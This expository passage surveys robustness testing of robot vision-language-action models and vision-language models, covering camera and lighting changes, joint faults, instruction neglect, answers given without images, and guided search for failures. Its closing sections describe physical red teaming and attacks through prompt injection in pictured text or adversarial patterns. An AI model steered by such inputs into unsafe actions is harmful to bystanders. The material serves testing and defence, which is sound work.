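Moving the camera also made runs vary more in duration, jerk and gripper movement for every model and every task group. Some other perturbations, such as altered lighting, made successful runs more alike in certain groups. Higham and colleagues suggest that a robot that normally succeeds either cleanly or by recovering from a bad grasp may lose the ability to recover, so that only the clean runs are counted as successes. If so, successful runs could become more alike even as the robot becomes less capable.

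### Faults in the robot's body

The same commands from the model can also produce different movements if the arm has changed. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated a seven-jointed arm in which one joint locked, lost part of its range or became stiff. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs with a healthy arm and in 48.4% with one joint locked, averaged over the seven joints. The success rate ranged from 87% when the locked joint was one near the gripper to zero when it was one that controls vertical movement.

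Much of this loss comes from the arm rather than the model, since an arm with a locked joint cannot reach some positions. Adding friction is a better test of the model, because an arm with a stiff joint can still reach every position it normally could. When Jo and colleagues raised the friction in one joint to 150 times normal, the average success rate fell to 61.4%, although they considered the tasks still feasible.

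They also locked a joint for a number of steps, then released it so that the arm worked normally for the rest of the run. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the robot completed the task. When the joint was released, the arm was in a position that π0.5 would not normally have reached, and the model often could not recover. In these runs, a mechanical fault started the compounding of errors in a closed loop.

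Jo and colleagues first used a standard geometric method to move the gripper as close as possible to where π0.5's commands would have put it. Average success fell slightly, even though they specified exactly which joint had locked. They then trained a small network to infer the fault from recent joint movements and adjust the commands, which raised success with a locked joint from 48.4% to 55.2%.

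### Repairing a known weakness

Developers can reply that such results show them what to fix. If a model fails when someone knocks the camera, developers can train it with the camera in many positions. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this reply.

They took recorded demonstrations in the LIBERO simulator and rendered the same instant from the usual camera and from a displaced one, which gave them 338,575 pairs of images. The correct movement is the same for both images in a pair. They trained π0.5 to produce that movement from either image and added a penalty for any disagreement between the two predictions. In the notation used earlier for flow matching, the training error for a pair is

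$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} + \lambda\, \big\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o_{\text{moved}}) - v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o_{\text{usual}}) \big\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}$ is the ordinary flow-matching error and $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction from noise towards a good movement.

When trained only on images from the usual camera, π0.5 succeeded in 16.8% of simulated runs with a moved camera. Training on the pairs without the penalty raised this to 79.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 87.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra views. Success with the usual camera did not fall. When Huang and colleagues applied the penalty to images of unrelated instants instead, success with a moved camera fell to 25.8%, which shows that the benefit depends on correct pairs.

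The starting figure probably makes a normal robot look weaker than it is, because Huang and colleagues switched off the camera on the robot's wrist to isolate the effect of the other camera. Higham and colleagues used a different version of π0.5, left the robot's cameras on, and found 69.7% in their first group of tasks.

The penalty also helped on a real robot arm. Huang and colleagues trained the arm on three tasks with three cameras, then tested it from three new camera positions. It succeeded in 48 of 90 runs after ordinary training and in 67 of 90 after training on the same data with the penalty. Both versions succeeded in about 80 of 90 runs from the familiar positions, so the penalty closed more than half of the gap. Even with the penalty, the arm failed at the hardest task, taking headphones off a stand, in 16 of 30 runs from the new positions.

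It is less clear whether a repair carries over to changes outside the training data, and the same study found mixed results even for camera position. When Huang and colleagues trained on only part of the range of positions, the penalty still helped with cameras further round the table, further away or turned at a larger angle. It did not help with height. In both training runs, a model trained with the camera raised by 8 degrees did worse at 15 degrees with the penalty than without it. They did not test whether training for camera position affects how the model handles poor lighting or clutter.

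Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, tried a wider range of changes. They defined 28 perturbations of images and instructions and kept some of them out of training. They trained each model on progressively harder perturbations and finished with clean data. The gains in success, in percentage points, were largest on the perturbations used in training:

| Model | Gain on trained perturbations | Gain on untrained perturbations |
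|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| π0 | 16.5 | 5.6 |

Nearly all of the gain carried over for OpenVLA-OFT, but only about a third did for π0. Jo and colleagues trained their correction network only on locked joints, but it also raised π0.5's success rate with the stiffest joints from 55.1% to 59.2%.

So a developer can often fix a weakness once someone has found it and collected data for it. The fix may also give some protection against similar changes, but nobody can tell how much without testing. Xie and colleagues also describe a conflict that may limit this approach. Training on corrupted inputs teaches a model to ignore differences, but precise work requires it to respond to small ones. At the junction, a dark patch beside the kerb may be a shadow the vehicle should ignore or a pedestrian it must stop for.

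### Beyond the simulated table

Nearly all of these figures come from one family of simulated tasks. Simulation made 93,800 controlled runs practical, but it also limits the conclusions they support. Chen and colleagues applied one perturbation at a time, whereas a warehouse camera may be dirty, slightly out of place and in dim light all at once. They fixed the perturbations in advance and did not search for the most harmful ones, so worse cases may exist. They also chose the perturbation strengths without measuring how often such conditions arise. A success rate of 63% under perturbation therefore does not estimate how often π0.5 would succeed in use.

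Tests on real arms are much smaller. Jo and colleagues repeated their fault experiment with a real robot that had to pick up and put down a bowl. With either of two joints locked, π0.5 failed in every trial, but it succeeded in most once they added the correction network. In the simulator, locking the same-numbered joints had lowered π0.5's score by only about ten points. The comparison is loose because the real arm was a different model, but it is a reason not to treat simulated scores as forecasts of real performance.

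None of these experiments involved a road vehicle. Blur and delay both occur in driving, so they are worth testing there, but driving tests would be needed to measure the size of their effect. Some of the tabletop results probably depend on objects staying where they are between attempts, as a dropped bowl usually does. On a road, pedestrians keep walking while the model computes.

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on a real robot arm to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by five centimetres. It did both almost perfectly. When they swapped the objects in the instructions, it failed to rotate the banana, even though it had practised both rotating and handling the banana. Tsagkas and colleagues had an interest in this result, because they had designed a competing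 model that succeeded after the swap. They attribute π0.5's failure to the design of its action expert, which processes images, words and the robot's position readings as a single sequence. They argue that when there are only a few demonstrations to learn from, this design makes the model more likely to tie each movement to the object that appeared with it in training.

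## Which of its inputs does the model use?

π0.5 rotated the carrot almost every time before Tsagkas and colleagues swapped the objects. Those successes did not show whether the model was responding to the word "rotate" or to the sight of a carrot, because the two always appeared together in training. The same difficulty arises with any model that has several input channels, because a correct output does not show which channel produced it.

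A vehicle that stops before turning left at the junction may be responding to a pedestrian in the camera image, a stop sign in the image, or the words "stop sign" in the passenger's request. An observer cannot tell which until a pedestrian steps out where there is no sign. LLaVA's plan for the junction with a red light began "Pay attention to the stop sign". The image contained no stop sign, so the model probably took it from the instruction.

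### Removing, replacing and contradicting an input

Experimenters can remove an input channel, for example by leaving the instruction blank or blacking out a camera. If the robot still succeeds, it did not need that channel for that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because a black image is unlike anything in the training data and may disrupt the model for that reason alone. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a test of VLMs in Polish, gives models the question without the image in one condition, and the image and any answer options without the question in another.

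Experimenters can also replace an input with a different but equally sensible one, such as a request for the tomato sauce instead of the soup, and check whether the output changes to match. They learn most when they arrange the scene so that each input would lead to a different movement, because they can then tell from the movement which input determined it.

### Ten robot models and seven changes

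*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on the LIBERO tasks under seven kinds of change. Five of the ten are OpenVLA or models derived from it, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. The table gives the average fall in success rate across all ten and the success rates of three.

| Change | Average fall (points) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera (%) | π0 (%) |
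|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 62 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 30 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Background texture | 23 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |

Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose reduced performance by far the most. With a moved camera, UniVLA fell from 95.2% to 4.3%, while π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its movements as tokens, fell only from 85.5% to 66.4%. Some of the changes were modest, as Fei and colleagues describe them, but others included moving the camera to as much as twice its usual distance and swinging it round the scene by large angles.

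The small drops in performance also need explaining. Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target. Five models, including π0, still performed well with the extra objects. Moving the target reduced performance much more, which suggests that the models had partly learned where the target usually is instead of how to find it.

With every camera blacked out, success fell almost to zero, so the models do depend on vision. With only the main camera blacked out, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of runs. Lighting mainly alters the main camera's view, so the wrist camera probably explains much of these models' tolerance of bad light. OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, lost between 50 and 72 points when the lighting changed.

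### Robots without instructions

Some of the rewordings were drastic, such as replacing "plate" with "the flat surface used for holding food". A model that copes with this may be good at language, may be picking out keywords, or may be ignoring the words. Fei and colleagues thought keywords were unlikely to explain it, because such rewordings remove them. To test the other two explanations, they left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before on LIBERO's Object tasks, so its tolerance of rewording on those tasks is not evidence that it is good at language.

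Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran the same test on three models and reported each group of tasks separately.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | Blank | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
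| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | Blank | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

The ten tasks in the Goal group share the same scene, so only the instruction identifies which one the robot should do. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored about 10%, which is what a robot would score by doing the same task every time.

The two studies disagree about OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues report a serious fall only in the Long group, whose tasks have several steps, while Fang and colleagues found the collapse in Goal. The Goal result is easier to believe, given how the groups are built. It also fits Fei and colleagues' own rewording tests, in which OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 53% of Goal tasks and at least 80% of tasks in every other group.

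Fei and colleagues overstate their case when they write that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely". Without instructions, π0 failed at most of the tasks it could otherwise do. Even OpenVLA-OFT failed almost every run when Chen and colleagues added an irrelevant clause in *LIBERO-MOR*, so irrelevant words can still change what a model does. Some of the rewordings in *LIBERO-Plus* also added irrelevant context, yet OpenVLA-OFT averaged 81.5% over all the rewordings. The effect must depend on the particular clause, or on the version of the model and how the testers set it up.

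### When the words and the scene disagree

Fei and colleagues next asked the robot for a different object in a familiar scene. Its success rate fell nearly to zero, and it usually carried out the task it had been trained to do in that scene. When asked for the butter in a scene where the training instructions had always named the alphabet soup, the robot put the soup in the basket.

Fang and colleagues built 50 such tasks and recorded which object the gripper touched, whether or not the robot finished the task. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of runs and the object from the original task in 83.6%. π0.5 did better, touching them in 30.8% and 65.6% of runs, respectively. When the researchers removed the original object from one set of scenes, average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could therefore do more of the requested tasks than they did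 with the original object present.

The arm may have gone to the original object because the scene overrode the words, or because that object stood where the robot had learned to find the requested one. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates these explanations and ran it on six VLAs.

Zhang and colleagues first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old position. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. A habit tied to either the scene or the instruction would send the arm to the old position, so they also left a scene unchanged and requested a different object in it. If the model relies on the scene, the arm should go to the usual target. If it recalls a location from the object's name, the arm should go to where that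 object stood in training. If it finds the object in the image, the arm should go to the object itself.

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the scene's usual target. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. The instruction did change the behavior of these last three models, but mostly by selecting a location learned in training. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports both kinds of failure in a simpler setting. In some scenes the word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was, and in others the arm took the top object whatever the instruction said.

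The distinction affects the repair. Fang and colleagues ran each model with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference between the two movements:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

A value of $\omega$ above 1 gives the words more influence. This raised π0.5's rate of touching the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5% with no further training. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same method on π0.5, success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. With the alphabet soup in a new position, the method reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 in 50 runs, and most of the arm's first grasps landed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. If the model partly uses the words to recall a memorised location, giving them more influence can strengthen the mistake. Zhang and colleagues also examined π0.5's internal workings and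 concluded that it often locates the moved object but still reaches for the old place.

### Two changes at once

All these tests either change one thing or set two channels against each other under otherwise clean conditions. Fei and colleagues also tested whether the damage each change does alone predicts the damage two do together. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six changes and each of the 15 possible pairs. They left out rewording because they thought its scores were misleading.

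Their measure is a covariance among successful runs. Let $q_i$ be the share of successful runs in which change $i$ was present, $q_j$ the same share for change $j$, and $q_{ij}$ the share in which both were present. Then

$$\Delta_{ij} = q_{ij} - q_i\,q_j$$

Take a new background and a moved camera, and suppose that there are 100 runs in each of four conditions. About 97.1 clean runs succeed (the rate from the main comparison), along with 85.75 with the new background, 57.3 with the moved camera and 37.7 with both. That makes 277.85 successes. The new background is present in (85.75 + 37.7) / 277.85, or 44.4%, of them, the moved camera in 34.2%, and both in 13.6%. So

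$$\Delta = 0.136 - 0.444 \times 0.342 \approx -0.016$$

If the covariance were zero, the effects of the two changes would multiply. The new background alone leaves 88% of clean success and the moved camera alone leaves 59%, so together they would leave about 52%, a success rate of 50.6%. The measured rate was 37.7%. The small negative covariance therefore corresponds to an extra loss of 13 percentage points that neither single test would have revealed.

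The covariance is negative for all 15 pairs. The interaction was statistically significant for 12 of them, and the three exceptions all involve lighting. Fei and colleagues suggest that the network's internal representations mix the factors, but they measured only outputs, so the cause is still uncertain. The result also comes from only one model.

If other models behave the same way, engineers who test one factor at a time and multiply the results will be too optimistic. Testing the combinations directly soon requires many tests. Six changes that are each either present or absent give $2^6 = 64$ conditions. If each change can be absent or have one of five strengths, the number rises to $6^6 = 46{,}656$.

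### Answers without an image

VLMs often neglect the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that early datasets of questions about pictures contained many that a model could answer from language patterns alone. For example, if the answer to most questions about bananas is "yellow", a model can score well on them without using the image. Researchers responded by balancing the answers, but later audits still found many questions that models could answer without the picture.

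*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and versions 2.5 and 3 of Google's Gemini Pro) on questions from six widely used benchmarks without the images, and without mentioning that the images were missing. The models kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. Luck explains part of this, because on questions with four options, a model that scores 75% with images would keep a third of its accuracy by guessing at random.

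Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than ten per cent on average. Luck cannot explain this result, so the questions evidently contain patterns that reveal many of the answers.

The models also described the missing images. Asadi and colleagues wrote questions about pictures in 20 categories without supplying any pictures. Every leading model they tested confidently described details more than 60% of the time on average, sometimes including a car's licence plate number. They call this a mirage and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds or omits details of an input it received. In a vehicle, a model that hallucinates might report a pedestrian on an empty crossing, while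 one that produces a mirage might give a complete and plausible description of the junction after the camera had failed.

The prompt's wording also affects the score. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. A test that asks for guesses can therefore underestimate how much a model answers from text when it isn't told that the image is missing.

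*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%), at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because five models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one correct answer 76% of the time ($1 - 0.75^5$). However, about two fifths of the questions were open-ended and much harder to guess.

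GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of the questions without an image, but also for 38.4% of the questions with the image attached. The study therefore does not count an empty answer as a sign that the model noticed the image was missing, and a vehicle's software should not either.

### Questions about driving

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) applied the missing-image test to road scenes in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about what surrounds a vehicle, what will happen next and what the vehicle should do. They tested 12 VLMs on these questions with clean images, with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, water on the lens and a crashed camera, and with no image. The models' answers scored about as well without images as with clean ones.

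Models can score well without images partly because of the questions and the scoring. In the driving data that Xie and colleagues used to build DriveBench, 78.6% of the answers about the vehicle's next movement were "going straight", so a model that always gave that answer would look competent. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but common scoring methods, including grading by another language model, can still reward fluent, plausible answers that have nothing to do with the picture. A high score without images may therefore reflect lenient scoring as well as good guessing.

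Most of the questions chosen were ones that GPT-4o could answer from a single image, so the pictures usually contained enough evidence. Impossible questions therefore don't explain why a model answered equally well without the pictures. The models showed some ability to recognize corrupted images, but they mentioned the damage only when asked about it directly. An engineer who uses a VLM as a planner would need other software to check that the camera is working.

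DriveBench measures how models answer questions, not how they drive, and the models it tested are old by 2026 standards. *MIRAGE* suggests that newer models still answer without images, but its results come from medical and general benchmarks and do not establish how often this happens in driving. Asadi and colleagues point to a check that any customer with black-box access could run, which is to remove the image and compare the answers. If the model's answers to a type of question hardly change, the image was not determining them.

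### Training data or architecture?

*APT* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that the training data is enough to make a shortcut attractive. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the image leaves almost no doubt about which instruction accompanied it, then $H(\ell \mid v) \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, and

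$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid v) \le \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action once the model has the image. The best model that uses only the image therefore has a training error at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best model that uses both. If each scene appears with only one task, $\varepsilon$ is zero and training does not reward the model for using the words. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, as in the Goal group, the uncertainty about the instruction is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, and the words become necessary.

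The bound shows that a shortcut would barely raise the training loss, but it does not prove that the model will learn it. *APT* adds the assumption that training favours the simpler solution. Experiments support at least the first claim. *LangForce* (2026) describes a VLA trained with the instructions hidden, which succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, with the same architecture throughout, hardly needs instructions for the Object tasks but fails without them on the Goal tasks.

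Training data can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same demonstrations differ. With the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate averaged 69.1% over the four LIBERO groups, while π0's averaged 18.5%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the architecture may matter too, because a VLA typically processes a few dozen vectors for the words and hundreds or thousands for the images, which may give the words too little influence.

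The carrot and banana experiment is also evidence that architecture matters. Besides π0.5, Tsagkas and colleagues tested OTTER, a VLA that leaves its pretrained VLM unchanged during training. It also failed after the swap, so keeping the VLM unchanged is not enough by itself. Their own model succeeded, but they also trained it differently, hiding its detailed visual features half the time, which discourages it from tying a movement to an object's appearance. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the benefit came from the design and how much from the training.

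In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture fixed and changed what two robot models were trained to predict. Both models had learned to generate future images, and were then trained to predict a compact description of the future instead. On a sample of 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, the best version of each model raised success from 55.3% to 64.5% for one and from 65.3% to 80.0% for the other. The prediction target can therefore affect performance greatly even when a model's design and demonstrations stay the same. However, a higher success rate does not show that the model uses its inputs as intended.

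The evidence for training data is the most direct, and developers can act on it. To make a vehicle respond to pedestrians rather than to the signs that usually accompany them, developers need scenes with pedestrians but no signs, and scenes with signs but no pedestrians. They can list a few such associations by hand, but a model trained on millions of images may have learned many others that they would not think of.

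## Can failures be found by searching for them?

In search-based testing, a program chooses the tests so that testers can look for weaknesses nobody thought to list. The program generates a scene or an instruction, runs the model in a simulator, scores how close the run came to failure, and uses the score to choose the next test. This needs only black-box access, because the score is based on what the robot or vehicle does.

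For the left turn, the program might vary when the pedestrian steps onto the crossing, and the score might be the smallest gap between her and the vehicle. Suppose the gap is 4 metres when she sets off at once and 2.5 metres when she sets off a second later. Both runs are safe, so a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish them. Because the gap is smaller in the second run, the program can try a longer delay, and after a few more runs it may find one at which the vehicle hits her.

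### Random scenes

The simplest programs pick scenes at random without using the score, which software testers call fuzzing. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first such generators for VLAs. It has ten settings: the type, position and orientation of the object the robot must handle, the same three for other objects on the table, the number of those other objects, the brightness of the light, and the position and angle of the camera. It rejects scenes whose task no robot could complete, such as putting an apple inside a drinks can.

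Wang and colleagues generated 18,604 scenes for four tasks and tested seven VLAs released between 2022 and mid-2024. The best model at picking up an object, a version of Google's RT-1, succeeded in 34.4% of 1,000 random scenes, although its developers had reported 92% on their own tests. The two figures come from different set-ups, so only part of the gap is due to the choice of scenes. The seven models averaged a 12.8% success rate for picking up an object and 0.5% for putting one object inside another. As of 2026, newer models do much better on such tasks.

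The team also repeated each of the 1,434 successful runs three times with the camera turned by up to 5 degrees and moved by up to 5 centimetres. Only 34% of the repeats succeeded. The team had run each original scene just once, so a few of the successes might have failed on a repeat even with the camera unchanged.

Random generation wastes many runs on scenes that reveal nothing new. Wang and colleagues name this as a weakness of their method and suggest guided search as a remedy.

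### Learning where the failures are

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, added the guidance. Their program first picks scenes as different as possible from those it has already run. Once it has seen at least one success and one failure, it trains a small statistical model to predict failure from the object's type, position and orientation. In one version, it then gives each candidate scene $c$ a score,

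$$\text{score}(c) = \alpha\, p_{\text{fail}}(c) + (1-\alpha)\, d(c), \qquad \alpha = \min\!\left(0.85,\ \tfrac{i}{N}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted chance of failure, $d$ is the distance from the nearest scene already tested (scaled from 0 to 1), $i$ is the number of the current test and $N$ is the total. The program runs the candidate with the highest score, records the result and retrains the predictor.

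Suppose one candidate scene has a predicted failure chance of 0.8 and a distance of 0.3, and a second has a chance of 0.4 and a distance of 0.9. At test 100 of 200, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the scenes score 0.55 and 0.65, and the program runs the second, less familiar one. At test 170, $\alpha$ is 0.85 and the scores are 0.725 and 0.475, so it runs the first, which is more likely to fail. The search therefore shifts from unfamiliar scenes to likely failures as testing proceeds.

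Kanwal and colleagues tried this on four VLAs with a simulated arm that had to pick up one of seven objects. Each search used 200 tests, with ten repeats. The table gives the share of tests that each model failed. For guided search, it shows the best version for each model.

| Model | Random scenes (%) | Scenes spread out (%) | Guided scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
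| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

Spreading the tests out found hardly more failures than picking them at random. Nearly all of the gain came from the predictor, so the failures must cluster in ways that a simple model can learn from a few dozen runs. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere, so searching offered no benefit. The experiment covers one easy task in simulation, and nobody knows whether failures in driving cluster in ways that are as easy to learn.

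### Moving a hazard into the robot's path

A robot can cause harm while completing its task. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases by adding one object, such as a knife or a fragile cup, to an ordinary LIBERO scene without changing the instruction. They call this physical red teaming. Red teaming means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

They first watched where the arm travelled and gripped in normal runs and put the object in one of those regions. They kept the scene only if the hazard occurred with a stand-in model and the task was still possible. The program then ran the model under test. If nothing harmful happened, it found the point $x^*$ where the gripper had come closest to the object (or, for grasping hazards, had closed nearest to it), and moved the object from its position $p_k$ towards that point:

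$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha_k\,\frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k \rVert}$$

The step $\alpha_k$ was one centimetre, or less if a full step would have pushed the object into something else. The search stopped when the hazard occurred or after ten moves.

The search produced the intended hazard in 64.9% of attempts with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π0.5, and the other four VLAs fell in between. In one group of scenes, π0.5 caused the hazard in 96.3% of runs and completed its task in 85.1%, so it did both in at least 81% of those runs.

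The 95.5% measures how often the search succeeded, not how dangerous the scenes are. When Zhang and colleagues reran π0.5 in the scenes they had refined on it, the hazard occurred in 59.3% of single runs, compared with 57.0% before any refinement. For π0.5, the careful starting positions and repeated attempts probably explain more of the result than the centimetre-by-centimetre search does.

OpenVLA was also the weakest of the six at ordinary tasks, so its lower figure does not make it the safest either. An arm that often fails to reach its target will also often fail to reach the knife beside it. OpenVLA-OFT raised success on ordinary tasks from 76.5% to 97.1%, but the search for failures then succeeded in 90.5% of attempts.

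The team tried the same idea on real robot arms controlled by π0 and π0.5, which normally completed three tasks more than 90% of the time. With a knife on the target object or cups in the way, the arm grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. There were only ten trials per task, but they show that the hazard also occurs outside the simulator.

### Judging a run without knowing the right answer

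These searches all depend on software that can recognise a failure. In a simulator, a program can check whether the robot has lifted an apple two centimetres off the table. It is much harder to write a check for every instruction a person might give, or to say exactly which path a vehicle should take through a junction. Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right.

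Metamorphic testing compares the outputs of two runs. The tester needs a rule for how the two outputs should be related, but does not need to know the correct output for either input.

Take an image of the junction with an empty crossing and the instruction "Turn left at the stop sign". The tester runs the model once and keeps the plan. Rewording the instruction as "At the stop sign, make a left" should leave the plan unchanged. Adding a pedestrian to the crossing should change it, because the vehicle must now wait. If a VLA produces a path $\tau$ instead of a written plan, the two rules become

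$$d(\tau,\ \tau_{\text{reworded}}) \le \delta, \qquad d(\tau,\ \tau_{\text{pedestrian}}) > \delta$$

where $d$ is a distance between paths and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the difference between two runs on identical inputs, or ordinary randomness will count as a fault.

The rules catch inconsistency, which isn't the same as error. A model that ignores the stop sign under both wordings passes the first test. A cautious model that waits even at an empty crossing fails the second, although it endangers nobody. Someone still has to decide which violations matter.

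In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tried five such rules on five VLAs. Three changes should not have affected the arm's path: a synonym for the verb, a different brightness, and an extra object ten centimetres from the target. Two others should have changed it: negating the instruction ("Don't pick the apple") and moving the target, which should shift the path roughly in proportion to the move. They started with 1,864 successful runs and made five variants of each, giving 9,320 pairs.

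Valle and colleagues measured $d$ as the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest rope that could keep two people connected while each walks along one of the paths without turning back. With a tolerance of 10 centimetres, 77% of the pairs broke their rule, compared with 48% at 20 centimetres and 25% at 30. Little can be concluded about the models from these percentages, because they chose the tolerances to be near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis.

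The metamorphic rules and ordinary goal checks flagged partly different failures, so a tester would want both. At the middle tolerance, 2,519 of the changed runs broke a rule and failed the goal check, 1,991 only broke a rule, and 1,776 only failed the goal check. Two experts watched videos of 192 of the failures and found that the goal checks tended to miss unstable grasps, minor collisions and needlessly long paths, while the metamorphic rules exposed many of these.

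The same method works for a VLM that only lists what is in a scene. If it lists a stop sign at the empty junction, it should still list one after the tester adds a pedestrian who does not hide the sign.

### What coverage can mean

Testers also need a way to tell which kinds of situation they have not tried. For conventional software, they measure coverage, such as the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. That measure is useless for a neural network, which performs almost the same arithmetic for every input.

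Wang and colleagues divided the table into small areas and counted how many had held the target object. Ten scenes covered about 10% of the areas, 100 scenes about 64%, and 1,000 scenes all of them. They took full coverage as a sign that they had run enough tests, but acknowledged that the measure may not be the best one. Even with full coverage, some positions may not have been tested in dim light or with a can beside the target. In Kanwal and colleagues' experiment with GR00T-N1.6, random and guided scenes each covered about 86% of the positions, but the guided scenes produced almost twice as many failures.

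Mavridou and colleagues propose measuring coverage in concepts that people use, such as "pedestrian", "rain" or "night". Their design, SemaLens, uses the caption-matching model CLIP to count the test images that match each concept:

$$\text{coverage}(c) = \big|\{\,x \in X : s(x, c) > \theta\,\}\big|$$

Here $X$ is the set of test images, $s$ is the CLIP similarity and $\theta$ is the user's threshold. Nobody has to label the images, and engineers can take the concepts from the operational design domain. The paper also proposes filling the gaps with images from a text-to-image model. It sets out a research idea and reports no coverage results.

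Such a measure would be most useful when the score is low. If 50,000 test images include only three of pedestrians at night, the engineers know what to collect next. A high score is harder to use. A test set can cover "pedestrian", "stop sign" and "low sun" without a single image that has all three, and *LIBERO-Plus* found that combined changes reduced performance more than their separate effects predicted. CLIP can also be wrong, for instance by matching a poster of a person to "pedestrian". The list of concepts also contains only what somebody put on it, so 100% coverage doesn't show that the tests included everything the system could encounter in an open world.

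The list can include cases that the engineers did not think of themselves. The seminar report by Zheng and colleagues describes work in which language models turn traffic rules and accident reports into test scenarios for vehicles and drones, and a coverage-guided search then refines those scenarios. Accident reports add cases that surprised someone, but only ones that have already happened.

### Inputs that someone chose on purpose

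Someone who wants a robot to misbehave can search for failures too. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker may manipulate the images, the instruction or the robot's readings of its own position. A VLA also inherits the weaknesses of the language model inside it, including prompt injection, in which the model follows commands in text that it should treat as information. Many VLMs can read text in a picture, so words on a roadside poster could influence a vehicle's plan. Researchers have also made visual patterns that mean nothing to a person but stop a robot from working or steer it towards a particular action.

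Redirecting a model doesn't always take an elaborate method. In one group of RedVLA's scenes, adding an ordinary object drew all six models away from their task, and none of them completed it in any run. π0.5 caused the intended hazard in 96.7% of its runs in that group. In *LIBERO-MOR*, an irrelevant clause caused OpenVLA-OFT to fail, even though no one had searched for the most harmful wording.

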